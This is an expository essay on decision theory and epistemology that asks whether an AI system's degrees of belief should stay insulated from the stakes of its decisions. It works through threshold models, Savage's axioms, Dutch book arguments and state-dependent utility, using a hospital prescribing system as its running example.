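# Should an AI system's beliefs be insulated from the stakes of its decisions?

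## What it means to insulate beliefs from stakes

A belief is insulated from the stakes of a decision if it stays the same when the stakes change and the evidence does not. The stakes are how much better or worse the decision's outcomes are, depending on whether a given claim is true. An agent acting under uncertainty needs both an estimate of what is true and a view of how much each outcome matters. Philosophers have long asked whether the view of what matters may influence the estimate of what is true, and the same question now arises for AI systems.

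Suppose an AI system that advises a hospital on prescriptions has read a patient's records and is 95% confident that a medicine is safe for her. In one version of the case, an error would give her a rash. In another, with the same records, an error would kill her. It seems right for the system to recommend the medicine in the first version and hold back in the second, but two different processes could produce that behaviour. The system might be 95% confident in both versions but require more confidence before it risks a death, in which case its belief is insulated from the stakes. Or the belief might not be insulated, and the prospect of a death might lower the system's confidence to, say, 70%, although it has learned nothing new about the patient.

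### Credence, utility and the decision threshold

The system's 95% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Full belief has no degrees, because someone who fully believes a claim simply takes it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lists three options on this view: believing a claim, disbelieving it, or suspending judgement. Philosophers have not settled how full belief relates to credence, so it is an open question whether a system at 95% also fully believes that the medicine is safe. Acceptance differs from both credence and full belief. An engineer who designs a bridge as though the ground were soft accepts that it is soft for the purpose of the design, but may well not believe it.

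To count as knowledge, a belief must at least be true and have what *What's A(t) Stake?* (2024) calls "sufficient warrant", such as good evidence. Some philosophers hold that whether someone knows something also depends partly on the stakes, a view called pragmatic encroachment.

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three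 utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, and the chance of rain were still 0.6, taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

The medicine case works in the same way. Let a correct recommendation earn 1, let a wrong one cost L, and let abstaining earn 0. If the system's credence that the medicine is safe is p, the expected utility of recommending it is

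p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Recommending is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more. Multiplying out gives p + pL ≥ L, and so

p ≥ L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the credence above which acting on a claim is better than not acting on it. (Exactly at the threshold the two options tie.)

| Cost of an error (L) | Decision threshold | Expected utility of acting at 95% | Better choice |
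|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | act |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | act |
| 99 | 0.99 | −4.00 | abstain |

A system that is 95% confident therefore acts when the loss from an error is 9 and abstains when it is 99, though its belief about the medicine is the same in both cases. It switches to abstaining at L = 19. A realistic loss for a death would be far above 99, which would bring the threshold closer to 1 but never to 1.

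Medical researchers have known this rule for decades, although doctors do not widely use it. In Pauker and Kassirer's model, a doctor should treat a patient who may have a disease if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Setting B to 1 and H to L gives the formula above. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, stress that the model assumes probabilities and utilities are independent, and that clinicians can break this assumption without noticing. If a clinic defines a disease as the recurrence of a blood clot and also measures the disease's harm by recurrent clots, it counts the same clots in both the probability and the utility.

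Researchers who work on language models have arrived at the same rule from the other end. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces some of the confident falsehoods of language models to tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so that guessing always pays. It proposes that test instructions state a threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the decision threshold solved for the penalty: a threshold of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the preprint prints a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out.)

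Setting the reward at 1 is only a choice of unit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85, but the rule is still to answer if p is above 0.85. The threshold depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change it. Armendt (2018), in *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*, accordingly distinguishes the size of the stakes from their odds, which are how the value of the claim's being true compares with the value of its being false. People use "high stakes" sometimes for one and sometimes for the other.

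An insulated credence can still be wrong, because insulation concerns what changes a credence, not whether it is accurate. The rule works well for a well-calibrated agent, meaning that claims it gives 95% come true 95% of the time. Suppose the medicines that the system gives a 95% chance of being safe turn out to be safe only 85% of the time. At L = 9, it expects to gain 0.50 from each recommendation but loses 0.50 on average, even though its belief may be perfectly insulated.

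### Four ways in which stakes can matter

An agent with insulated beliefs still takes the stakes into account. They can move its decision threshold, as above, and can matter in at least three other ways.

The stakes can justify gathering more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds instead of one, so that they withhold treatment at low probabilities of disease, treat at high ones, and order a test in between. The value of a test depends on the stakes. Suppose a flawless test could settle whether the medicine is safe for this patient. With the test, the system earns 1 in the 95% of cases where the medicine is safe and 0 in the rest, for an expected 0.95. Without it, the system can expect 0.90 when L is 1, 0.50 when L is 9, and 0 when L is 99, because it then abstains. So the test is worth 0.05, 0.45 and 0.95 respectively. If it costs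 0.10, the system should skip it when an error means a mild rash and order it in the other two cases. The size of the stakes matters as well as the odds. Multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand leaves the threshold for giving the medicine unchanged but makes the test worth a thousand times as much, while its price stays the same. The test result will change the system's credence, but high stakes give it no reason to expect one result over another.

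Stakes can also be evidence. Suppose one room in ten in a building holds valuables, and guards stand outside 90% of those rooms and 10% of the others. Anyone who sees a guard should raise their credence that the room holds valuables from 10% to 50%. *Stake-Invariant Belief* (Armendt 2007) gives another example. John leaves the house without worrying about an afternoon storm, then learns that his sister is spending the day offshore in a small sailboat. He now has more to lose from a storm. He may also have learned something about the weather, since she might have gone out only because she had good evidence that it would be clear or, as Armendt adds, that it would be exciting and dangerous. If John's credence shifts because of this new evidence, his belief is still insulated from the stakes.

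The remaining case is a direct change in the credence, where the stakes rise and the degree of belief changes even though the evidence has not. Only this breaks insulation. The hospital system whose credence falls from 95% to 70% because a life is at risk would be an example. Armendt calls an insulated belief "stake-invariant" and the opposite "stake-sensitive". By a stake-sensitive belief he means a single lasting state of belief that has one strength when the stakes are small and another when they are large, so that nobody could state its strength without first saying what depends on it. The change can also be a loss of precision. Armendt's *Pragmatic Interests and Imprecise Belief* describes a theory by the economist Robert Nau in which a sharp probability widens into a range as the stakes rise.

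These influences are hard to tell apart from the outside. In another of Armendt's examples, a student asks you where in a paper by the philosopher Frank Ramsey a certain example occurs, and you reply that it is in the last section. Then a radio station calls and asks you the same question in a quiz, with an overseas holiday as the prize. Now you hesitate. You might want more confidence before you answer, or you might be searching your memory harder because the prize makes the effort worthwhile. You might have taken the prize as a hint that the question is tricky. Or your belief itself might have weakened. Because the hesitation fits all of these explanations, it is poor evidence that your belief has weakened. Similarly, if an AI system declines to answer when someone tells it that lives are at risk, that is poor evidence that its belief has weakened.

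Pascal's wager raises a separate issue, though it can look like a direct influence of stakes on belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes it as an argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps to believe. The reason to believe is an enormous payoff that comes from having the belief. In the medicine case, by contrast, the payoff depends on whether the claim is true, since the patient lives or dies depending on whether the medicine is safe, whatever anyone thinks about it. A patient who would recover faster if she were convinced that her treatment works has a Pascalian reason to be convinced, even if nothing else depends on whether it works. Armendt doubts that the two issues are completely separate, but he sets the wager aside, and the question of insulation is clearer without it.

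### What counts as an AI system's belief

The hospital example assumes that an AI system can have a credence, such as 95%. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, hold that a state counts as a belief mainly because it disposes an agent to reason and act in ways that make sense if the claim is true. They have in mind predictions such as a 72% chance that a patient has a certain condition. For readers who find "belief" too strong a word for a machine, they offer "belief-like states" and suspect that little would be lost. The choice of term also matters little for insulation, because a number that guides decisions can change with the stakes whatever it is called.

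In some systems, such as belief networks, a credence is easy to find. A belief network is a diagram in which each node represents a claim or a variable, arrows connect nodes that depend directly on one another, and conditional probabilities give the strength of each dependence. An engineer can read a credence off a node, change the payoffs elsewhere in the program, and check whether the credence has changed.

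Language models have no node labelled as a belief, so researchers use at least three substitutes. One is the output probability, which the model assigns to each possible answer when it generates text. Another is stated confidence, the number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is. A third is a probability inferred from the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases from each of three areas, including kidney disease screening, and gave each model 16 prompts about every case. For the kidney cases, some prompts asked how likely the disease was, and others asked for a decision under varying penalties for missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then looked for the single hidden number per case that best predicted all the responses. For the most capable models, one number predicted the responses well, and the model's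 stated probability alone had over 90% of that number's predictive power. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

These measures can give different results because they do not measure quite the same thing. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared output probabilities with stated confidence in four models, including the older GPT-4o. Each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other, and their analysis of the models' internal activity suggests that each captures only part of a richer internal state. Training can also teach a model to state a probability that does not match the information it uses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, test for this mismatch by checking whether a patient's true condition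 still helps predict the model's decision after accounting for its stated probability. If it does, the decision drew on information that the stated probability left out.

Chance can also cause disagreement. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers may reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote before answering. A probability inferred from choices also depends on the researcher's assumptions about how the model weighs outcomes and turns a probability into a choice.

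It therefore matters which measure an experimenter uses. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the view of the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein that a belief should show itself in accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and not in one verbal report. So experiments such as those in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compare stated confidence with actual decisions, under the same payoffs as in the threshold formula. Suppose the hospital system reports "95%" when a rash is at stake and "70%" when a life is. The stakes have changed its stated confidence, but they may not have changed the probability that drives its choices. Armendt makes a similar point about people, whose stated confidence can vary with the importance of the matter while the underlying belief stays the same.

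## The argument for degrees of belief that ignore stakes

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey proposed that a degree of belief is the extent to which someone is prepared to act on a claim. He rejected the idea that it is a feeling whose strength we discover by introspection. He held, as Armendt quotes him, that having any definite degree of belief implies a willingness to bet on the claim "at the same odds for any stake". On this account, a degree of belief that changed with the stakes would not be definite.

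Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who would pay up to $0.90 for it has a betting quotient of 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines this number as the amount lost if the claim is false, divided by the stake, which here is the ticket's payout. Ramsey measured stakes in "ultimate values", meaning how much the outcomes matter to the person, rather than in money. His condition therefore doesn't require the same person to pay up to $90,000 for a ticket that pays $100,000, which few people would do. If losing $90,000 would ruin her, the loss might count for −100 and the net gain of $10,000 for only 5. The large bet is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 to her, so she should refuse it even though her credence is still 0.9.

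### The same condition as an axiom

The statistician Leonard Savage built this independence into the theory of rational choice in the 1950s. He started from preferences between acts and listed axioms from which he could derive both a probability and a utility for the agent. His fourth axiom, P4, requires someone who would rather win a prize if event A happens than if event B happens to make the same choice between A and B for any other prize. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014) gives the example of two horses at equal odds, where a gambler who prefers to put $1,000 on one of them should prefer that horse for other sums too.

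Expected utility shows why. Let x be the prize and y what the gambler gets if she loses. The bet on A exceeds the bet on B in expected utility by

(P(A) − P(B)) × (u(x) − u(y)).

The second bracket is positive whenever winning is better than losing, so a bigger prize can strengthen her preference but cannot reverse it. Savage reasoned in the other direction, concluding that the agent considers A more probable if no change of prize reverses her preference.

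P4 provides a test for beliefs that change with the stakes. Suppose an agent's credence in a claim is 0.9 when the prize is $1 but 0.6 when it is $100. If she can bet either on the claim or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which she has counted 75 red balls out of 100, she will bet on the claim for $1 and on the urn for $100, which violates P4. An agent whose credences all shifted without changing their order would pass this test, but Savage's other axioms guarantee so many events to compare that only one set of probabilities fits the order.

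Anscombe and Aumann (1963) reached a similar result by a different route. They considered acts whose results depend on an uncertain event, such as a horse race, and allowed those results to be lotteries with known chances. Their basic axioms yield a separate utility scale for each state of the world. If $10 scores highly on the scale for rain, rain may be likely or money may be especially useful when it rains, since either would produce a high score. They therefore added an axiom, state independence, requiring the agent to rank the lotteries the same way in every state. Apart from their zero points, the scales then differ only by a constant factor for each state, and that factor serves as the state's probability. Because the same factor multiplies the utilities of large and small prizes, it cannot vary with the size of the prize. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that state independence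 brings a "substantial loss of generality", since it excludes agents who value the same prize differently in different states.

According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the separation of belief from value rests on P4 and the axiom before it. Even theorists who want weaker foundations tend to keep P4. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) replaces Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts should ignore the cases in which they turn out the same, with two weaker conditions. It keeps P4, calling it Outcome Independence. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* suggests that P4 may not always hold, because someone with only a vague idea of how likely B is might let the choice between A and B depend on the prizes, or on whether she expects a gain or a loss.

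However, P4 itself needs justification. An agent that violates P4 has no probabilities in Savage's sense, but it might reply that it doesn't need them. There are three arguments that the agent would be making a mistake.

### Counting the cost twice

An expected utility calculation already multiplies the harm of an error by its probability. If the utilities include all the bad effects of the error, the credence does not need to be adjusted for them. An agent that also lowers its credence because an error would be harmful therefore counts the harm twice.

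In the medicine case, a correct recommendation is worth 1 and an error −9, so at a credence of 0.95 the expected value of recommending is 0.50. If the system lowers its credence to 0.85 because it is worried about the error, with no new evidence, the expected value becomes 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50, and the system abstains. If 0.95 was well calibrated, a system that kept to it over a hundred such patients would gain 95 from correct recommendations and lose 45 from errors, for a net gain of 50, while the system that lowered its credence would gain nothing.

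Lowering the credence from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces the odds from 19:1 to about 5.7:1. This has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the loss from an error by 3.4. The system therefore behaves as though that loss were about 30, although whoever set its utilities chose 9.

Fantl and McGrath argue that stakes affect whether a belief is justified, but they still accept the main premise. In a passage that Armendt quotes, they say it should be common ground that having a lot at stake on a claim is not, by itself, evidence for or against it.

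Grave decisions may call for more caution than the expected-utility formula provides, and Armendt observes that people usually do choose more conservatively when the stakes are high. That extra caution can go into the utilities or the decision rule, where others can see it and change it. If it goes into the credence instead, a doctor who reads "85%" cannot tell how much of the doubt comes from the patient's records. She may well add her own caution to the system's, and so count the stakes a third time.

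If the records themselves support a degree of belief of only 0.85, the system should hold 0.85 even when nothing worse than a rash is at stake.

### One fact, several decisions

A single fact can matter to a trivial choice and a grave one at once. Suppose the hospital system is deciding whether to skip a question on a routine form and whether to approve a penicillin injection, and both decisions depend on whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. If the stakes set its credence that she is not allergic, that credence might be 0.95 for the form and 0.70 for the injection, even though the claim and the records are the same for both. But if an agent has only one credence in a claim at a time, the stakes of particular decisions cannot set it.

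Several philosophers have defended that last premise. Michael Bratman, in a passage that Armendt quotes, says that a reasonable agent does not normally believe a claim relative to one context and not relative to another at the same time. Robert Stalnaker gives a reason for this when he describes belief states as general capacities that would serve our ends "whatever they happened to be". Beliefs that changed with our ends would lack this general use, just as a map redrawn to suit one journey would be of little use for the next, or to anyone else.

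A defender of stake-sensitive belief can reject the premise and say that the system has one credence relative to the form and another relative to the injection. Richmond Thomason, who works on both human and artificial reasoning, comes close to this view. He thinks that reasoners assemble their beliefs for each occasion from a stock of potential ones, leaving out the less plausible when the risk is high. In a passage that Armendt quotes, he writes that "a belief can disappear in the presence of risk" even though the evidence hasn't changed.

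Relative credences are hard to combine, though. Suppose the choice of a lunch menu depends on whether the patient has any allergies, and the injection depends on whether she is allergic to penicillin. The system might give 0.90 to "she has no allergies", because only lunch is at stake, and 0.70 to "she is not allergic to penicillin". But the first claim entails the second, so the second must be at least as probable. The system could avoid this by setting every credence according to the highest stakes of any current decision. Then its confidence that she has no allergies would drop as soon as someone began to consider an injection, and recover once the injection was cancelled.

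If beliefs varied with the stakes, it would also be harder to learn what anyone believed. Armendt points out that people often hide their interests, and asks whether we would stop understanding what someone believes if we did not know what he thought was at stake. The same problem arises when one program passes a probability to another that will use it for a different decision. These difficulties don't prove that stake-sensitive belief is impossible, but they show that it would be poorly suited to much of what we ordinarily use beliefs for, because people and programs carry conclusions from one decision to the next.

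### The sure loss

The third argument is meant to show that an agent with stake-sensitive credences can lose money whatever happens. Suppose again that an agent has a credence of 0.9 in a claim at small stakes and 0.6 at large ones. A bookmaker sells her a hundred tickets at $0.90 apiece, each of which pays $1 if the claim is true. He then pays her $60 for one ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

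| Trade | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a hundred $1 tickets for $90 | +$10 | −$90 |
| Sells one $100 ticket for $60 | −$40 | +$60 |
| Total | −$30 | −$30 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. If higher stakes raised her credence instead of lowering it, the bookmaker could reverse the trades and still guarantee her a loss.

She values the hundred small tickets together at $90 and the large one at $60, although they pay exactly the same in every circumstance. Ramsey thought it would be absurd for someone's choices to depend on the form in which the options were presented. She would have this problem even if no bookmaker exploited it. Armendt, following Ramsey and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, reads Dutch books as a dramatic device for bringing out such problems.

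The argument assumes that an agent's credences fix the prices at which she will buy and sell bets, and that it is irrational to value the same thing differently under two descriptions. It also assumes, less plausibly, that because she would make each trade on its own, she would make all of them together. A hundred small bets on one claim add up to a large bet on it, and an agent who responds to stakes may notice this as her bets accumulate.

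Suppose that her credence falls linearly as the total she has at stake on the claim rises, from 0.9 with nothing at stake to 0.6 with $100 at stake. She then values n tickets together at n × (0.9 − 0.003n) dollars, so a hundred are worth $60 to her. She will pay at most what each ticket adds to the value of those she already holds, which is about $0.90 for the first, $0.60 for the fiftieth and $0.30 for the hundredth. The hundred prices add up to exactly $60, the sum she receives for the large ticket, so she breaks even instead of facing a sure loss.

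Her escape means that she offers only $0.30 for the last ticket, although her credence never falls below 0.6. She values the ticket at $0.60, but buying it makes her slightly less confident, which takes about $0.30 off the value of the 99 tickets she already holds. The price she will pay for a bet therefore no longer measures how strongly she believes the claim, and Ramsey's account relied on that connection. She must also keep track of everything she holds to avoid the loss. If a hundred copies of an AI system each bought one ticket without knowing about the others, each would pay $0.90, and an owner who sold the large ticket for $60 would lose the $30.

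She could also protect herself by quoting separate prices for buying and selling. *Upping the Stakes and the Preface Paradox* represents beliefs as a gap between two such prices, which widens as the stake grows relative to the value of the evidence. Suppose she buys small tickets at $0.88 and sells them at $0.92, but at a stake of $100 would pay no more than $60 and accept no less than $97. The bookmaker can still sell her a hundred small tickets for $88, but he must now pay her $97 for the large one, so she gains $9. No combination of one large and many small trades can guarantee her a loss as long as her buying price per dollar of payout at one stake never exceeds her selling price at another. The double-counting argument still applies to her, because she would turn down the $100 ticket at $70 even though, at her buying price for small tickets, it would be worth at least $88.

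### The package principle

The weak assumption is the package principle, that the value of several things held together is the sum of their values when held alone. This is false as a general rule about goods. Armendt gives the examples of a hen and a rooster, which are worth more together, and a coat and a sweater, which are worth less. The value of an extra bet may also depend on how much the bettor already has.

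Critics have used such cases against a more famous Dutch book argument, the one for the laws of probability. Suppose a man would pay $0.30 for a $1 ticket on one horse and $0.30 for a $1 ticket on another in the same race, but values a $1 ticket on "one of those two wins" at $0.50. His probabilities break the rule that the probabilities of incompatible events add up. If he buys the two tickets and sells the combined one, he loses $0.10 whichever horse wins. The critics reply that he may value two tickets held together at less than the sum of their separate values, so he need not accept all three trades.

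Armendt answers that anyone who makes this reply because quantities of value interact should also give up stake-invariance. Two bets on the same claim are equivalent to one bet on it at higher stakes. If the values of the two bets interact, the odds change with the stakes and don't express a single degree of belief. A theory that treats degrees of belief as stake-invariant has already set such interactions aside. He concludes that defenders of finite Dutch books may appeal to stake-invariance without being ad hoc, because most theories of belief already assume it.

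This helps the case for the laws of probability, but it weakens the sure-loss argument for insulation. For bets on a single claim, the package principle and stake-invariance are nearly equivalent, so using the principle to prove that credences must ignore stakes assumes nearly all of the conclusion. Armendt says he has offered no conclusive argument for stake-invariance.

Dutch books with infinitely many bets need a further assumption. Imagine a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, and a man who gives each ticket a probability of zero. For any ticket, he would give away a bet that pays $1 if that ticket wins. If he gave away all these bets, he would be certain to owe $1, but after any finite number of them he faces no guaranteed loss. Stake-invariance lets him keep adding one bet to another, but no finite series of additions produces the infinite package. An agent whose credences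 are fully insulated from stakes could therefore still question this Dutch book, so a defence of finite Dutch books does not automatically extend to it.

### What would a stake-sensitive belief be like?

The sure-loss example treats the agent as having two credences, but Armendt has in mind a single state that would correspond to a set of fair betting quotients. The stakes would determine which quotient measures the state's strength. He suspects that people sometimes have such beliefs, though he thinks the ways this happens are often not rational.

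Clear cases of stake-sensitive belief are hard to find, because news about stakes is often also evidence, as with the storm and the sailboat. In another of Armendt's examples, John's grocer, Daniel, offers him a large wager that the dinner contains peanut products. John could sensibly become less confident that the dinner is peanut-free just because a grocer may know what is in the food. Suppose instead that a guest mentions her severe peanut allergy, which is not evidence about the ingredients. If John recalls nothing new about the recipe but believes less strongly that it is free of peanuts, his belief would seem to be stake-sensitive.

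Armendt's best candidate for a rational case of belief that varies with the stakes involves beliefs about one's own future choices. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him the next day, in whichever city an appointment book names. The book is based on highly reliable predictions of where he will be. When fleeing to Aleppo looks better to him, he becomes more confident that he will go there. But then Death is probably waiting in Aleppo, so staying in Damascus looks better, and he becomes less confident that he will go. Under plausible assumptions, he ends up with a credence of one half in going to each city. Along the way, his credence that he will go to Aleppo rises and falls with how good going there seems, and Armendt sees nothing irrational in that.

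He allows for another reading, in which the man notices his preferences changing and treats this as evidence about what he will do. The man's belief would then be responding to evidence. Even on the first reading, the case applies to little beyond predictions of one's own actions. How much a man likes an option can affect whether he takes it, but a patient's allergy does not depend on what her doctor would prefer.

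Armendt leaves open whether theories should include stake-sensitive beliefs, because the answer depends on what a theory is for. He notes that a model for building artificial reasoners might differ from one that suits logic or epistemology.

### If evidence is what one knows

All these arguments involve comparing an agent's credences while holding its evidence fixed. That is hard to do if the evidence depends on the stakes. On one influential view, a person's evidence is everything she knows, and a claim's probability is conditional on that evidence, so every claim she knows has a probability of 1.

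Suppose a woman knows that her local library closes at six, and someone offers her a bet that pays a penny if she is right but takes her house if she is wrong. If her belief has a probability of 1, the bet is worth 1 × $0.01 − 0 × (the value of the house), or one penny, and she should take it. No potential loss could be large enough to change this, because the decision threshold is always below 1. Daniel Greco's "Probability and Prodigality" (2013) discusses this as the prodigality problem. According to *Decisions and Higher‐Order Knowledge* (2017), such agents "will be inclined to risk everything" when they bet on what they know.

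Pragmatic encroachment offers a way to avoid this problem. If knowledge depends on stakes, the woman may no longer know when the library closes once her house depends on it, and the probability may fall to, say, 0.98. She keeps her house, but the probability has changed even though she has learned nothing about the library. Her belief might even count as insulated, strictly speaking, because her evidence is what she knows, and that changed along with the stakes. To exclude such shifts, a definition of insulation needs an account of evidence that does not depend on stakes.

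This response also makes bets harder to value. An agent needs to know what her evidence is to work out what a bet is worth, but her evidence now depends partly on the bet. Brian Weatherson, who thinks practical interests play a role in knowledge, discusses this problem in his chapter *Evidence*. His character Parveen sees someone who looks like her friend Rahul in a restaurant. A bet is worth $50 to her if her evidence includes the fact that Rahul is there, but perhaps only $45 if it includes only the fact that someone who looks a lot like him is there. Averaging the two values gives less than $50, which supports the sensible verdict that she should not choose the bet over a sure $50. But Weatherson calls the averaging formula "barely better than arbitrary", and it applies only to this special case.

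*Decisions and Higher‐Order Knowledge* proposes instead to link higher-level goods with higher-order knowledge, such as knowing that one knows, so that ordinary knowledge no longer gives a claim a probability of 1 when the risk is high. A simpler response is to deny that knowing a claim gives it a probability of 1. If the woman's credence about the library is 0.999 and her house is worth $200,000, the bet has an expected value of about −$200, so she should refuse it and can do so without lowering her credence.

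## Whether beliefs and values can be separated at all

The double-counting argument depended on knowing the hospital system's utilities. Lowering the system's credence had the same effect on its choices as raising the loss from an error, and looked like a mistake only because someone had already set that loss. An observer who sees only the choices could attribute them to either a lower credence or a higher loss, and some theorists conclude that behaviour does not reveal a division between beliefs and values.

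### One set of choices, many credences

Suppose the walker with the umbrella now puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and her utilities are unchanged. Someone else could describe her as putting the chance at 0.5 but caring 0.4 times as much about what happens in rain and 1.6 times as much about what happens in dry weather.

| Description | Act | Utility in rain | Utility if dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
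| Rain at 0.2 | take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rain at 0.2 | leave it | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Rain at 0.5 | take umbrella | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Rain at 0.5 | leave it | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The two descriptions agree about every act she could consider. If P is her credence in a state of the world and u is her utility for an outcome in that state, then

P × u = Q × (u × P/Q)

for any other credence Q above zero. Here P/Q is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for rain and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dry weather. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the second description lets the value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs.

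Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, describes someone who is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. She seems to give the event a probability of one half, but she would make the same choices if she gave it a probability of one third and valued prizes twice as much when it happened. An exchange rate could cause such a doubling. If the dollar's value in euros depends on the event, a prize worth a fixed amount in dollars is worth a varying amount in euros. The probability an observer infers from her choices then depends on which currency the observer treats as stable.

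The axioms of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann allow the second description, because multiplying all utilities in a state by a positive number does not change how prizes rank in that state. The axioms yield a unique probability only if the observer also assumes that each prize has the same utility in every state, which no choice can confirm.

Each of the walker's two possible credences stays the same when the prizes grow, so the algebra does not make an insulated agent sensitive to stakes. But an observer comparing two decisions can have trouble telling whether the agent lowered its credence or gave the harm more weight, because with suitable utilities both explanations fit the same recommendations.

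Choices reveal more when the agent can influence the event. For example, a farmer can reduce the chance of crop failure from 0.5 to 0.2 by irrigating, and does so when her contract rewards a good harvest. Any alternative description of her choices must multiply her probability of failure by one factor and her probability of success by another, using the same two factors with and without irrigation. The resulting probabilities must add up to 1 in both cases, which is possible only if both factors are 1. Baccelli proves a general version of this result, assuming that the cost of exerting influence does not vary and that the scaling of utilities does not depend on the act. In an earlier paper, Baccelli argued that any complete solution must draw on preferences that extend beyond choices.

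### Preferences over claims instead of bets

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory of choice in which agents rank claims by how welcome their truth would be, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem. Acts are claims that the agent can make true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that the key axiom is averaging: if two claims cannot both be true and one is better than the other, the claim that one or the other is true ranks between them. Unlike Savage's theory, Jeffrey's does not need artificial gambles that can attach any prize to any event, but without them an agent's preferences often do not determine her probabilities.

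Suppose rain has probability 0.2 and desirability −4, and dry weather has probability 0.8 and desirability 1, so that the average is 0. For a constant c, replace the probability P and desirability d of every claim with

P′ = P × (1 + c × d) and d′ = d / (1 + c × d).

With c = −0.375, the factor 1 + c × d is 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for dry weather. Each now has a probability of 0.5, and their desirabilities become −1.6 and 1.6. The average desirability is still 0, and the ranking of all claims stays the same as long as the factor is positive for each claim.

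This freedom is narrower than in the umbrella case, because the change in a claim's probability must depend on how desirable the claim is. A negative c makes unwelcome claims more probable and welcome ones less so, while a positive c does the reverse. The same preferences can therefore fit a level-headed agent, a pessimist with milder dislikes, or an optimist.

*An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes rankings that allow these transformations from rankings that fix the probability. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, any c other than zero would give some claim a negative probability, so only the original probabilities remain. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions this solution and a second, which starts with the agent's judgements about which of two claims is more probable, as well as her preferences. The second solution uses information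 about beliefs that doesn't come from the preferences.

Some readers take the theory as a reason to stop looking for a separate utility function. In the discussion of the blog post *Probability is real and value is complex*, its author finds it practical to think of agents as having expected values for everything that are not derived from a utility function.

### Caution as distorted belief

Even if everyone agrees on the utilities, an observer may be unable to tell a cautious rule from a gloomy belief. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced multiplier preferences to model an agent who has a best estimate P of the probabilities but does not fully trust it. As Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, defines them, the agent considers every alternative distribution Q and values a plan at the minimum of

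(expected utility under Q) + k × (relative entropy of Q with respect to P).

Relative entropy measures how far Q departs from P. The positive number k measures the agent's trust in her estimate, because a large k makes distant alternatives count for little. The Q that gives the minimum is proportional to

P × exp(−u/k).

This exponential tilt raises the probability of bad outcomes. If k = 5 and a plan has a 1% chance of disaster and a utility of 0 otherwise, the tilt multiplies the odds of disaster by exp(loss/5).

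| Utility of disaster | Odds multiplied by | Effective probability of disaster | Expected utility at 1% | Value of the plan to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 7.4 | 6.9% | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| −20 | 54.6 | 36% | −0.20 | −2.15 |
| −40 | 2,981 | 97% | −0.40 | −17.14 |

The values in the last column are less severe than the effective probabilities alone would imply, because the minimum includes the relative-entropy term. At a utility of −10, for instance, someone who simply believed that disaster had a 6.9% chance would value the plan at −0.69. The effective probability describes how the agent would make small adjustments to the plan, such as giving up a little in the ordinary case to soften the disaster.

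If Q is the agent's belief, it is very sensitive to the stakes, since doubling the harm raises it from 6.9% to 36% with no new evidence. But Strzalecki shows that the agent would make the same choices if it kept its belief at 1% and averaged −exp(−u/k) instead of u. On that description, the belief is insulated from the stakes, and the caution comes from a more sharply curved utility function.

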